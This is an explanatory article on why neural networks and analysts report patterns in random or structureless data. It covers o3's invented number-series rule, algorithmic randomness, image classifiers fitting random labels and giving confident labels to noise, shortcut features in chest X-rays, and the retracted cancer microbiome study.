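# How neural networks report patterns in random or structureless data

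## What it means to find a pattern that is not there

Neural networks sometimes report a pattern in data that contain none. Ishikawa, Todo and colleagues (2025), in *The Idola Tribus of AI*, gave OpenAI's model o3 the numbers 54, 74, 24, 5 and 23, which they had generated at random, and asked for the regularity behind them. The model answered that each number comes from reversing the digits of the previous one, then alternately adding and subtracting 29. This rule gives the second number correctly, since 54 reversed is 45, and 45 plus 29 is 74. For the third number it gives 47 minus 29, which is 18, but the series has 24. The last two numbers do not fit either.

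Statisticians call such an answer a false positive, meaning a report of a pattern, effect or object that is not there. The mistake o3 made is a useful example because anyone can check it by hand, although the model dates from April 2025 and there are now stronger ones. Researchers have found similar errors in programs that transcribe speech, describe images and analyse tables of data.

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through layers of simple arithmetic. The input might be the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each of several labels. The arithmetic depends on adjustable numbers called weights, often billions of them, which a training algorithm sets. The algorithm runs the network on an example, measures how far the output falls short of a goal (the training objective), shifts the weights slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this a very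 large number of times.

A language model is a neural network first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a huge body of writing. Developers then train it further towards other goals, such as giving answers that human raters prefer. The model writes by predicting one piece of text, adding it to what is already there, and predicting again. It starts from a prompt, which contains the user's question, any data the user has pasted in, and often instructions from the developer.

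An image classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" gives both a score even for a blank picture. A language model can write that there is no pattern, but whether it does depends on its training and its prompt.

### Structure, randomness and compression

Arithmetic is enough to show that o3's rule is false. Showing that the five numbers have no rule at all is harder, and first requires a definition of randomness. The usual definition, which goes back to the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov in the 1960s, is based on compression. A sequence has structure if a computer program shorter than the sequence can print it, and it is random if the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the sequence itself. *Algorithmic Randomness* (Downey and Hirschfeldt, 2019) gives the example of the instruction "print 01 1000 times", which is much shorter than the 2,000 digits it produces.

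This definition rules out some formulas that fit the data. Any five numbers lie on the curve of some polynomial of degree four or less, so a formula for 54, 74, 24, 5, 23 exists, but it generally needs five coefficients and saves no space. Chance can also produce a true rule that saves almost nothing. Ishikawa and colleagues also used the random series 86, 24, 59, 48, 32, in which o3 correctly observed that the numbers in odd positions fall by 27 while those in even positions rise by 24. Describing the series this way takes four numbers and an instruction to interleave them, instead of five numbers. The definition is imprecise for sequences this short, because the length of a description depends on the programming language. The choice of language matters very little for long sequences.

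Most long sequences are random in this sense, which can be proved by counting. There are 2^n strings of n binary digits but fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 digits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can shrink by more than ten digits. *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Calude and Longo, 2016) applies the same count to ordinary file compression. The best compression program it cites saves 13.6% on average, and a random string of 2,048 digits has less than one chance in 10^82 of shrinking by that much.

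A sequence's origin is not enough to certify that it is random because, as the philosopher Thomas Icard points out, a chance process may produce an object that is not random. A fair coin can alternate between heads and tails for twenty flips, and that outcome is exactly as likely as any other sequence of twenty flips.

A sequence can pass many tests for randomness and still have a pattern. The counting numbers in binary, written one after another from 0, begin 011011100101110111. In the long run, every block of digits appears in this sequence as often as it would in fair coin tosses, but anyone who knows the rule can continue it forever. Downey and Hirschfeldt trace how mathematicians kept adding tests to exclude such cases until 1966, when Per Martin-Löf defined a random infinite sequence as one that passes every test of a very general computable kind, though no one can run all of those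 tests.

Finding a short description of data therefore proves that the data has structure, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it is random. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that, although randomness has a precise definition, it is impossible to prove that a given number is random if the number is long enough. Suppose a program checks every possible proof, one by one, until it finds a proof that no program as long as itself can print a particular number. It then prints that number. This contradicts the proof, so in a sound system of mathematics the program never finds one.

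Experimenters use null data, which are built or altered so that the relationship being looked for is absent. They may draw numbers from a random number generator, record silence, or shuffle each column of a table separately so that the values in each row no longer belong together. Although the experimenters know how these data arose, they can't assume the data contain no regularities, because large datasets always contain some.

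### Regularities that come from size alone

Calude and Longo take their examples from Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a collection must be before some kind of order has to appear. The string 01100110 contains no three equal digits that are evenly spaced. Adding a ninth digit always creates such a triple, because a 0 completes positions 1, 5 and 9, and a 1 completes positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 binary strings of length nine contain at least one such triple, so even a randomly generated string of that length must have one.

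Any party of six includes three people who all know one another or three who are all strangers to one another, regardless of who knows whom. Each guest either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three. Suppose a guest knows three. If any two of those three know each other, they and the first guest are a trio of acquaintances. If none do, the three are a trio of strangers. The same argument, with acquaintances and strangers swapped, covers a guest who is a stranger to three.

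The same reasoning applies to databases of any kind. For any specified type of correlation, a large enough database must contain an instance, even if its entries came from throwing dice. Calude and Longo also argue that most correlations in very large databases are spurious, by which they mean that the correlations appear in a randomly generated database. The existence result is solid, but the claim about "most" correlations needs more care. Their count treats every possible database as equally likely, and measurements of rainfall or blood pressure are not drawn at random from all possible strings of digits. Their mathematics therefore gives no estimate of how many correlations in a real hospital's records are false, though it does show that a regularity in a large dataset is weak evidence of anything on its own.

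### Apophenia and the clustering illusion

People make the same mistake. Francis Bacon wrote in 1620 that the human understanding supposes more order in the world than it finds, and counted this among the "idols of the tribe", the phrase that Ishikawa and colleagues borrowed for their title. The German psychiatrist Klaus Conrad coined the modern term, apophenia, in a 1958 study of how schizophrenia begins. In Conrad's account, as *Do delusions have and give meaning?* describes it, a patient first feels unbearable tension, like an actor's before going on stage, and then a delusional meaning arrives as a revelation and relieves it. Psychologists have since used the term more broadly. *The neuromodulator of exploration*, a paper on dopamine and personality, uses it for a general tendency to perceive meaningful patterns and causal connections where there are none, which healthy people also have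 to varying degrees.

The clustering illusion is a narrower error, in which people think the streaks and clumps in a random process must have a cause. Random sequences are clumpier than people expect. Ten tosses of a fair coin include a run of at least four identical results about 46% of the time. In *Connecting the dots*, van Prooijen, Douglas and De Inocencio (2017) showed 264 Americans ten sets of ten random coin tosses and asked them to rate each set from 1 (completely random) to 7 (completely determined). The average rating was 2.82, which is nearer the random end. Someone who sees only ten tosses has some reason not to answer 1, and one of the sets happened to be perfectly symmetrical.

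Grant, Balser and colleagues (2014), in *A False-Positive Detection Bias as a Function of State and Trait Schizotypy*, ran an experiment closer to what researchers now do with AI models. They showed 131 healthy volunteers 216 strings of fifteen letters, each for three quarters of a second, and asked whether the string contained a word. A third of the strings contained a real word, a third contained a made-up word, and the rest were random letters. Volunteers reported a word that was not there 5.45 times on average, and only four never did. They made this mistake more often with made-up words than with random letters. The average is a poor guide to the rate in the general public, since some of the recruiting advertisements asked for people who had had telepathic or similar experiences.

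When writers apply these words to neural networks, they describe only the outward behavior of reporting order where there is none. Conrad's term also covered a feeling of significance, and a network's wrong rule for five integers is not evidence that it has such a feeling.

### Empty inputs, artefacts and overstated effects

"A pattern that is not there" can describe three different situations. In the simplest, the input has no structure of the relevant kind, such as random integers, a silent recording, or a picture of pure noise. Any specific finding is then false, and comparing it with the input often shows this, as with o3's rule.

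A dataset can also contain a pattern that comes from the way people put it together. Suppose a laboratory photographs all its diseased leaves in the morning and all its healthy ones at noon. Brightness then predicts disease, and a network that learns to use it has found a real pattern in the photographs, but not one that holds for leaves in general. Brightness here is a shortcut feature, meaning that it predicts the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with the phenomenon under study. Testing the network on more photographs taken the same way will only confirm the result. To expose the artefact, researchers need to test it on leaves photographed under other conditions.

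Reports can also exaggerate effects that are real but weak. A drug that shortens a week-long cold by two hours might be described as an effective treatment, or a faint correlation might be presented as a cause. It would be wrong to say that there is nothing in the data in these cases. The remedy is to state how large the effect is and how uncertain it is.

All of these differ from the better-known problem of language models inventing facts, such as a court case that never took place. Catching an invented case requires knowledge from outside the conversation, whereas the data that a false pattern misdescribes are in the input, or at least in the dataset. Ishikawa and colleagues therefore chose number series, so that a wrong answer could not result from missing background knowledge.

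### P-values, selection and negative controls

Chance produces regularities, so an analyst needs a way to judge whether a given one is more than chance would produce. The common tool is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no effect. Suppose a coin lands heads in nine of ten tosses. A fair coin gives a split of nine to one or worse, in either direction, in 22 of its 1,024 possible outcomes, so the p-value is about 0.02. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Details Concerning Algorithmic Randomness* starts from the usual procedure, which is to fix a significance level and reject the hypothesis of no effect when the outcome would be improbable at that level. Many fields use 5%. A p-value of 0.02 does not mean that the coin has a 2% chance of being fair, because that chance also depends on how common unfair coins are.

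A 5% level means that one test in twenty comes out positive when there is nothing to find. Now let an analyst run twenty independent tests on null data. Each has a 0.95 chance of correctly finding nothing, so all twenty do with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. If the analyst publishes the one positive result and leaves out the other nineteen, readers see a finding at the 5% level and have no means of knowing that the procedure behind it was more likely than not to yield one. This is selection: trying several analyses and reporting the most favourable. Large tables make it very easy. A table with 1,000 columns has 499,500 pairs of columns, and at the 5% level about 25,000 of those pairs would look related even if every column were noise. The economist Gary Smith, whom Calude and Longo quote, remarked of statistical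 relevance that "it can even be found in tables of random numbers".

A stricter threshold helps if the number of tests is known. With twenty tests, requiring a p-value below 0.0025 brings the overall risk of a false positive back to just under 5%. But the number is often unknown, because analysts forget what they tried, and training a neural network involves searching more candidate patterns than anyone could list.

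A negative control removes the need to count how many tests were run. The experimenter runs the whole procedure, including any picking of the best result, on null data and records how often it still reports a finding. If the analyst with twenty tests did this on 1,000 shuffled copies of a table, about 640 of the runs would produce a "discovery", so a discovery in the original table would be weak evidence of a real pattern. The method works equally well when the procedure's inner steps are hidden, so it suits neural networks. However, it does not detect artefacts. Shuffling the labels on the leaf photographs removes the link between brightness and disease along with every other link to the labels, so a procedure that treats morning light as a sign of disease still passes.

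### Three candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why neural networks report patterns that are not there. The first is inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer some patterns over others that fit the data equally well. It could lead a network to impose a favoured kind of pattern on data that have none. The second is the training objective, which may have rewarded giving an answer over admitting that there was nothing to find. The third is the prompt. For example, o3 was asked to explain "the regularity in the following number series", which presupposes that there is one.

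## Image classifiers trained on random labels or shown pure noise

Image classifiers have no prompt that could mislead them, so their mistakes on null data must come from their design, their training or the data. Researchers have studied these mistakes by randomising the labels before training, and by showing meaningless images to classifiers already trained on real ones.

### Perfect accuracy on random labels

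In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues replaced every label in standard image datasets with a random one and trained ordinary networks on the result. The smaller dataset, CIFAR-10, has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes, including frogs, ships and trucks. With random labels, one frog might be labelled a truck and the next a ship, and nothing in a picture helps to predict its label. A network with about 1.65 million weights still learned to give all 50,000 pictures their assigned labels. Training used the same settings as with the true labels and took only modestly longer.

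The table below also covers ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Training accuracy is the share of training pictures to which the network gives the same label as the dataset, and test accuracy is the same share for pictures kept out of training. Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual safeguards against memorising in all four runs.

| Dataset and labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy of guessing |
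|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 85.75% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 9.78% | 10% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.53% | 59.80% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95.20% | 0.11% | 0.1% |

After training on random labels, the CIFAR-10 network got 978 of the 10,000 test pictures right, where guessing would get about 1,000. The experiment is a negative control on training itself. Training accuracy fails the control because it is high even when the labels have no link to the pictures, while test accuracy passes because it stays near chance.

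Zhang and colleagues then replaced the pictures with random pixels too. The networks still fitted the training set perfectly, and they began to fit it sooner than with real photographs and random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because photographs of the same kind of object resemble one another, which makes it hard to give them different labels, while noise images all differ greatly from one another.

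### How a network can memorise

A small construction in the same paper shows why a network can fit random labels. It projects every training image onto a line, chosen so that the images become separate points. Just before each point, it places one unit of the network, which outputs zero to its left and rises steadily to its right. It then sets the units' weights one at a time, from left to right, so that each point gets its label (written as a number). Each unit outputs zero at all the earlier points, so setting its weight doesn't change the labels already fitted.

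It is possible to construct a network with 2n + d weights that fits any labelling of n images of d numbers each. Zhang and colleagues cropped the CIFAR-10 pictures to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, or 2,352 numbers, so about 102,000 weights would be enough to fit any labelling of the 50,000 pictures. Their network had sixteen times as many. The construction proves only that a solution exists, and trained networks may memorise labels differently.

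Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information, while the network's 1.65 million weights, at the usual 32 bits each, take up about 53 million bits. The network therefore does not compress the labels, and fitting them does not show that they have structure. But a network of the same size trained on the true labels does well on new images, so size alone does not show whether a network has learned structure.

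That was a puzzle for learning theory, which had traditionally explained good test results by limits on what a model can fit. One standard measure, Rademacher complexity, essentially measures how well a family of models can fit random labels. Its maximum is 1, and Zhang and colleagues expect networks like theirs to come close to that, where the measure no longer gives a useful guarantee about test error. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it doesn't help to suppose that training implicitly confines networks to a small set of simple rules. If it did, networks couldn't fit random labels, and their training error on those labels would be high.

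### Real patterns before noise

Part of the answer is the order in which networks learn. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) gave random labels to between 20% and 80% of a training set and measured accuracy on clean pictures during training. Accuracy peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as it fitted the wrong labels. The network had first learned what the correctly labelled pictures have in common, then memorised the exceptions.

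They also trained a network 100 times from different random starting points, each time for a single pass through the data. With real data, the network got many examples right in nearly every run and many others wrong in nearly every run. With noise in place of the pictures, the examples were all about equally hard. One would expect this if the network relies on shared patterns where they exist, since some pictures fit a pattern better than others.

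The mathematics is clearest for deep linear networks, a simplified kind whose output is a weighted sum of the inputs. *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) recounts that these networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first and fit the noise late in training. A pattern shared by thousands of pictures produces a stronger correlation than an accident of one mislabelled picture. Learning the shared patterns first is one form of simplicity bias. Ordinary networks are not linear, so the evidence that they also learn in this order is mainly experimental.

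Stopping training early can therefore protect a network when some of the labels are correct, but not when all of them are random, because the network then has no real pattern to learn first and memorises the labels given time. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, was the best of the safeguards they tried at limiting memorisation without harming accuracy on real data. Yet the ImageNet network of Zhang and colleagues still fitted 91.18% of its random labels with both dropout and a penalty on large weights.

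### What random labels leave behind

A network trained on random labels still learns about the structure of the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) studied the first layer, whose weights act as small filters that slide over the image. They proved that, for normally distributed inputs, the main directions of variation among these weights line up with the main directions of variation in the images (their principal components). The proof relies on symmetry. Random labels and random starting weights have no preferred direction, so any preferred direction in the trained weights must come from the images. The same alignment appeared in experiments with real photographs.

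Maennel and colleagues trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, then trained it further on 25,000 new pictures with real labels. It learned the real labels faster than a network starting from scratch, even after they rescaled its weights to rule out weight size as the explanation. In a small network, drawing the first-layer filters at random from a distribution with the same directions of variation gave nearly the whole benefit without any random-label training.

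Under other settings, the later layers became so specialised to the random labels that many of their units stopped responding to new pictures, and further training went more slowly. In the paper's main example runs, final test accuracy was also lower than without pretraining on random labels, whether or not training had sped up. Sensible-looking filters are weak evidence that a network has learned its task, because they can come from the pictures alone.

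### Confident labels for meaningless images

A classifier trained on true labels can still identify objects in images that contain none. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for such images using AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, and LeNet, a small network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their evolutionary search began with random images, altered them at random, and kept an altered image whenever the classifier gave it a higher probability (the classifier's confidence) for some class than any earlier image had received for that class.

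The search took fewer than 50 rounds to produce, for each of the ten digits, static that LeNet labelled as that digit with 99.99% confidence. It was less successful on ImageNet, where changing pixels one by one gave a median confidence of only 21.59% over the 1,000 classes after 20,000 rounds, although 45 classes reached 99%. The researchers then switched to a drawing method that favours symmetry and repetition. This raised the median to 88.11% in 5,000 rounds, though people still could not recognise the images.

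A viewer who is told the label can often see where it came from. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Such cues are enough to separate one class from the other 999, so the search could succeed without adding the rest of the object. AlexNet also gave the same label as GoogLeNet, a network of a different design, to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet.

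These figures reflect extreme selection, because the search discarded every image that did not raise the score. They show that confident false labels exist and are easy to find, but not how a classifier treats unselected noise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) measured this separately, using slightly blurred images made of shuffled or random pixels. A CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence in its top label was 82.5% on this noise, compared with 94.9% on real test images. The MNIST classifier's average confidence on noise was lower, at 46.3%. A classifier that treated noise as uninformative would give each of the ten classes 10%.

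### Softmax and the missing "none of these"

The last step of most classifiers is a formula called softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. If the score for class k is f_k, its probability is

p_k = e^(f_k) / (e^(f_1) + e^(f_2) + … + e^(f_K)),

where K is the number of classes. The probabilities always add up to 1, so they have to go to the listed classes. The nearest a classifier can come to "none of these" is to give every class the same probability, which is also what it should do for a real object that might equally well belong to any of them.

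Softmax also depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 25 for "cat" and 20 for "dog" give the same 99.3% confidence in "cat" as scores of −20 and −25. If low scores mean that an image has little in common with either animal, softmax discards that information.

Hein and colleagues proved that for a large family of networks the differences between class scores grow without limit. A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input. Multiplying all the pixel values of an image x by a growing number α moves the image outwards along a straight ray. The regions are convex, so the ray can't re-enter a region it has left, and since there are finitely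 many regions, it must eventually stay in one. From then on each score is a linear function of α, and the score with the largest slope rises further and further above the others.

Suppose that in the final region the score for "cat" is 0.5α + 1 and the score for "dog" is 0.3α + 2. The "cat" score minus the "dog" score is then 0.2α − 1.

| α | "Cat" score | "Dog" score | Lead of "cat" | Confidence in "cat" |
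|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.3 | −0.8 | 31% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 73% |
| 20 | 11 | 8 | 3 | 95% |
| 50 | 26 | 17 | 9 | 99.99% |

The input has not become any more like a cat. The theorem holds for almost every direction, under the mild condition that no two classes have exactly the same slopes within a region.

A common correction, temperature scaling, divides all the scores by a constant before softmax. With a constant of 10, the lead at α = 50 drops to 0.9 and the confidence to 71%, but at α = 500 the confidence is again above 99.99%. *On Mixup Training* (2019) found that networks corrected with temperature scaling were noticeably more overconfident on random noise than networks trained with mixup, which uses blends of two pictures as training data.

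The result depends on the architecture. Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, an older design in which every class score approaches zero far from the training examples, so all classes get nearly equal probability there. This difference is a clear example of inductive bias, because the two kinds of network could give the same predictions on all the training data and still behave in opposite ways far from it.

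Pixel values have a maximum, so a real image can't be scaled up indefinitely and the theorem does not strictly apply to it. To test how much this matters, Hein and colleagues scaled up noise images until the classifier reached 99.9% confidence, which took a median factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10, and then forced the pixels back into the permitted range. Confidence remained above 95% for 99.9% of these images. Nguyen and colleagues offer a broader explanation that doesn't require unbounded inputs. A classifier learns boundaries that divide the whole space of images into classes, and the region it labels "starfish" is vastly larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy.

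### Remedies, and how newer classifiers do

One possible fix is to add a class for the fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their networks with this extra class and ran the search again. For ImageNet, median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%, but for the digits the search still reached 99.99% after fifteen rounds of retraining. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that such a class works only for images close to the examples that define it. They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "anything else". It put bottles and cans under "anything else" but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

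Another approach keeps the original classes and trains the network to spread its probability evenly across them when shown noise. Hein and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence on noise from 82.5% to 10%, the lowest possible value, with no loss of accuracy on real pictures. But average confidence was still 76.4% on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related dataset with different classes. Li and colleagues report that using real photographs as the counterexamples lowered accuracy by more than ten percentage points on altered versions of pictures that the network should recognise.

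A user can also reject any image whose confidence falls below a threshold, without changing the network. This often works on blank images. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, set the threshold so that 95% of genuine photographs passed. With a vision transformer, a newer type of network, this threshold rejected every plain black, white and grey image. Two more elaborate detection methods, applied to a different network, accepted all of them. Thresholds do much worse on unfamiliar photographs. Across 14 ImageNet models, Li and colleagues found that on average more than 60% of pictures from outside the known classes passed the threshold. They attribute this to the confidence measure itself rather than to tuning, because confidence measures how clearly one label outscores the others, and an aeroplane may happen to have the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

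Changes to the architecture can stop the scores from growing without limit. Many current networks include layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) argues that a single such layer is enough to keep predictions stable far from the training data. Stable predictions can still be confident, however, because a score lead that stops growing at 9 still gives the top class a probability of 99.99%.

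Recent work suggests that a classifier may separate noise from photographs internally even when its output labels don't show the difference. In *[Re] Pure Noise to the Rescue of Insufficient Data* (2026), CIFAR-10 networks put every pure-noise image into class 2, 4 or 6, which are bird, deer and frog in the dataset's usual numbering. But in the network's internal representation, the noise images formed a cluster separate from all ten classes, and the output layer had no label for that cluster.

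A model may not answer "unknown" even when that option is available. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) tested seven vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, and included "unknown" among the possible answers. When noise degraded the picture, Qwen3 32B chose "unknown" 81% of the time and Gemma 12B 78%, while the smaller Qwen3 8B and LLaVA 7B never did. For blacked-out pictures, even Qwen3 32B and Gemma 12B rarely chose it, at 5% and 9%. All seven models had the "unknown" option, so the list of answers cannot explain the difference between them.

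## Classifiers that succeed on features unrelated to the question

A network that has memorised random labels does no better than guessing on new pictures, so a held-out test set reveals the problem. Shortcut features are harder to catch because they predict the label in the held-out data too. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, cite a cancer classifier that scored well on its test images by relying on rulers. The rulers predicted cancer in those photographs because they were present when a dermatologist already suspected it.

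Developers usually make a test set by setting aside a random part of their data. Here the same clinics had produced both parts in the same way, so a ruler was as good a clue in the test pictures as in the training pictures.

### Chest X-rays that reveal the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) measured how much a shortcut can inflate a test score. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was labelled in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. Zech and colleagues attribute the high rate at Mount Sinai to sicker patients and looser labelling.

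They scored their networks by AUC, the probability that a network ranks a randomly chosen image with pneumonia above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on held-out images from those hospitals, but 0.815 on images from Indiana. When they tested it on the same held-out images one hospital at a time, its score fell to 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH, so part of the 0.931 must have come from telling the hospitals apart.

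The hospital is easy to identify from an image, and knowing it helps predict pneumonia. Another network identified the hospital correctly for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, while about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Ranking the images by hospital alone therefore gives an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia.

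Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from each of the two hospitals, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
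| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the two hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, knowing the hospital did not help the network predict pneumonia, and it did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. As the gap between the rates grew, the test score rose and the Indiana score fell. A developer who chose among these five networks by test score would pick the one that did worst in Indiana. The Indiana scores have a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia.

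### Microbes that seemed to identify cancers

A similar problem led to one of the best-known retractions in cancer research. Sequencing a tumour produces millions of short stretches of DNA or RNA called reads. Most are human, but some may come from bacteria or viruses in the tissue. In *Microbiome analyses of blood and tissues suggest cancer diagnostic approach*, Poore, Kopylova and colleagues (2020) searched for microbial reads in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large US collection of sequences from 33 types of cancer. They trained machine-learning models to recognise each type by its microbes, and reported distinctive signatures for 32 of the 33. Most of the models were between 95% and 100% accurate. They also reported signatures in patients' blood, which raised hopes of a blood test for cancer. The study helped to launch a company, Micronoma.

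The models were combinations of many small decision trees, not neural networks, but any model flexible enough to find a shortcut in a table of numbers can fail in the same way.

Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023), in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, became suspicious because many of the models relied on microbes known only from the sea, from plants or from extreme environments. They found two errors, the first of which was in the counting. Poore and colleagues had treated an average of more than a million human reads per sample as non-human. They then compared the reads with a database that held 59,974 microbial genomes but not the human genome. Many draft bacterial genomes mistakenly contain human DNA, so human reads matched bacteria. In one bladder tumour, the original count for *Streptococcus* was 327,985 reads, and the recount was one. Ge, Lu and colleagues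 (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples*, extended the comparison to 4,550 samples and found that half of the original counts they compared were at least 56 times too high.

The second error was in a later step called normalisation. Laboratories handle and sequence tissue differently, which shifts the counts, and Poore and colleagues used a procedure called Voom-SNM to remove these differences. Only one of the 17,625 samples contained any reads from the virus *Hepandensovirus*, and it contained two. But after normalisation, 71 of the 79 samples of a rare adrenal cancer had the same value for the virus, 3.078874655, and only 77 samples of any other kind had a value that low. The virus became the most important feature for recognising this cancer. Steven Salzberg, one of the critics, pointed out in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to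 retraction of Nature article* (2024) that the virus infects shrimp.

### How an absent microbe becomes predictive

Gihawi and colleagues could not tell exactly where the normalisation went wrong, but a simpler invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the North laboratory sequenced all the tumours of cancer A and the South laboratory all those of cancer B. An analyst adds 1 to each count, because zero has no logarithm, and then takes the logarithm. Across all the common microbes, the analyst finds that North's values run 0.4 too high and South's 0.3 too low, and so subtracts 0.4 from every North value and adds 0.3 to every South value. For a microbe that no sample contains, the result is as follows.

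| Sample | Cancer | Laboratory | Raw reads | Logarithm of (reads + 1) | Correction | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | North | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 2 | A | North | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| 3 | B | South | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| 4 | B | South | 0 | 0 | +0.3 | +0.3 |

The correction makes sense for microbes that are present, but it gives the absent microbe a value that depends only on the laboratory. The rule "below zero means cancer A" is therefore right for every sample, including held-out samples, because they come from the same laboratories and get the same corrections. If North sequenced a tumour of cancer B, the rule would misclassify it.

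Machine-learning researchers call this data leakage, meaning that information about the answer reaches the model's inputs by a route that won't exist when the model is used in practice. The analyst never supplied the cancer types to the correction, but information about them leaked in because cancer type was linked to laboratory, as it often was in the real data. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026) note in *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* that for ten types of cancer, including adrenal cancer, all the data came from a single sequencing centre at the University of North Carolina.

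To test how well models could classify tumours from the effects of normalisation alone, Gihawi and colleagues selected 66 kinds of microbe and 12,803 tumours for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data contained nothing a model could learn from. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values and ran the original classification code. Across the 32 cancer types, the models recognised a median of 94% of tumours of the target type and rejected a median of 90% of the others. For 14 types, they did at least as well as the original models.

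This looks conclusive, but a zero can become predictive without any leakage, as Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, pointed out. Microbiome researchers often divide each microbe's share of a sample by the geometric mean g of all the shares in that sample, then take the logarithm. They first add a tiny constant ε to avoid zeros. For an absent microbe the result is

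ln(ε / g) = ln ε − ln g,

which depends only on g. In Austin and Korem's simulation, ε was 0.000001 and g was typically 0.018 in one group of samples and 0.0009 in the other. The absent microbe's value was therefore about −9.8 in the first group and −6.8 in the second, which separated them perfectly. The calculation uses nothing from outside the sample, so it can't leak a label. It turns the absent microbe into a measurement of all the others.

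Austin and Korem, who had both co-authored the original team's reply to its critics, found the same effect in three of the four real examples that Gihawi and colleagues had given. They do not claim to have ruled out leakage or vindicated the original study. Their argument weakens the experiment with the zeros as proof of leakage, but it does little to support the biological claim, because the other counts in each sample were mostly wrong.

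### Reply, retraction and reanalysis

Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024), the original team, defended their conclusions in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They stated that the normalisation was not given the cancer types, and they found human DNA in only about 1% of the genomes in their original databases. They also trained separate models on the samples from each sequencing centre, so differences between centres couldn't help, and found that the raw counts predicted cancer type as well as the normalised ones. Performance dropped, as it should, when they scrambled the labels or shuffled the counts.

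Some of these points are weaker than they seem. The correction in the invented example has no access to the cancer types either. Ge and colleagues explain that a few contaminated genomes can cause large errors, because the contamination usually consists of sequences that occur many times in human DNA, and a single such sequence can match a hundred thousand human reads. Shuffling can't reveal that a model depends on the laboratory or, in the leaf example, on the light in the photographs.

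The comparison within centres is the best of the arguments, but it does not remove every difference in sample collection. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Microbial Associations in Human Cancer*, divided the data by centre in the same way and predicted cancer type without microbial data. Using only the record of which site supplied the tissue, they got a median AUC of 0.92. A model could therefore do very well within one centre by recognising where the tissue came from.

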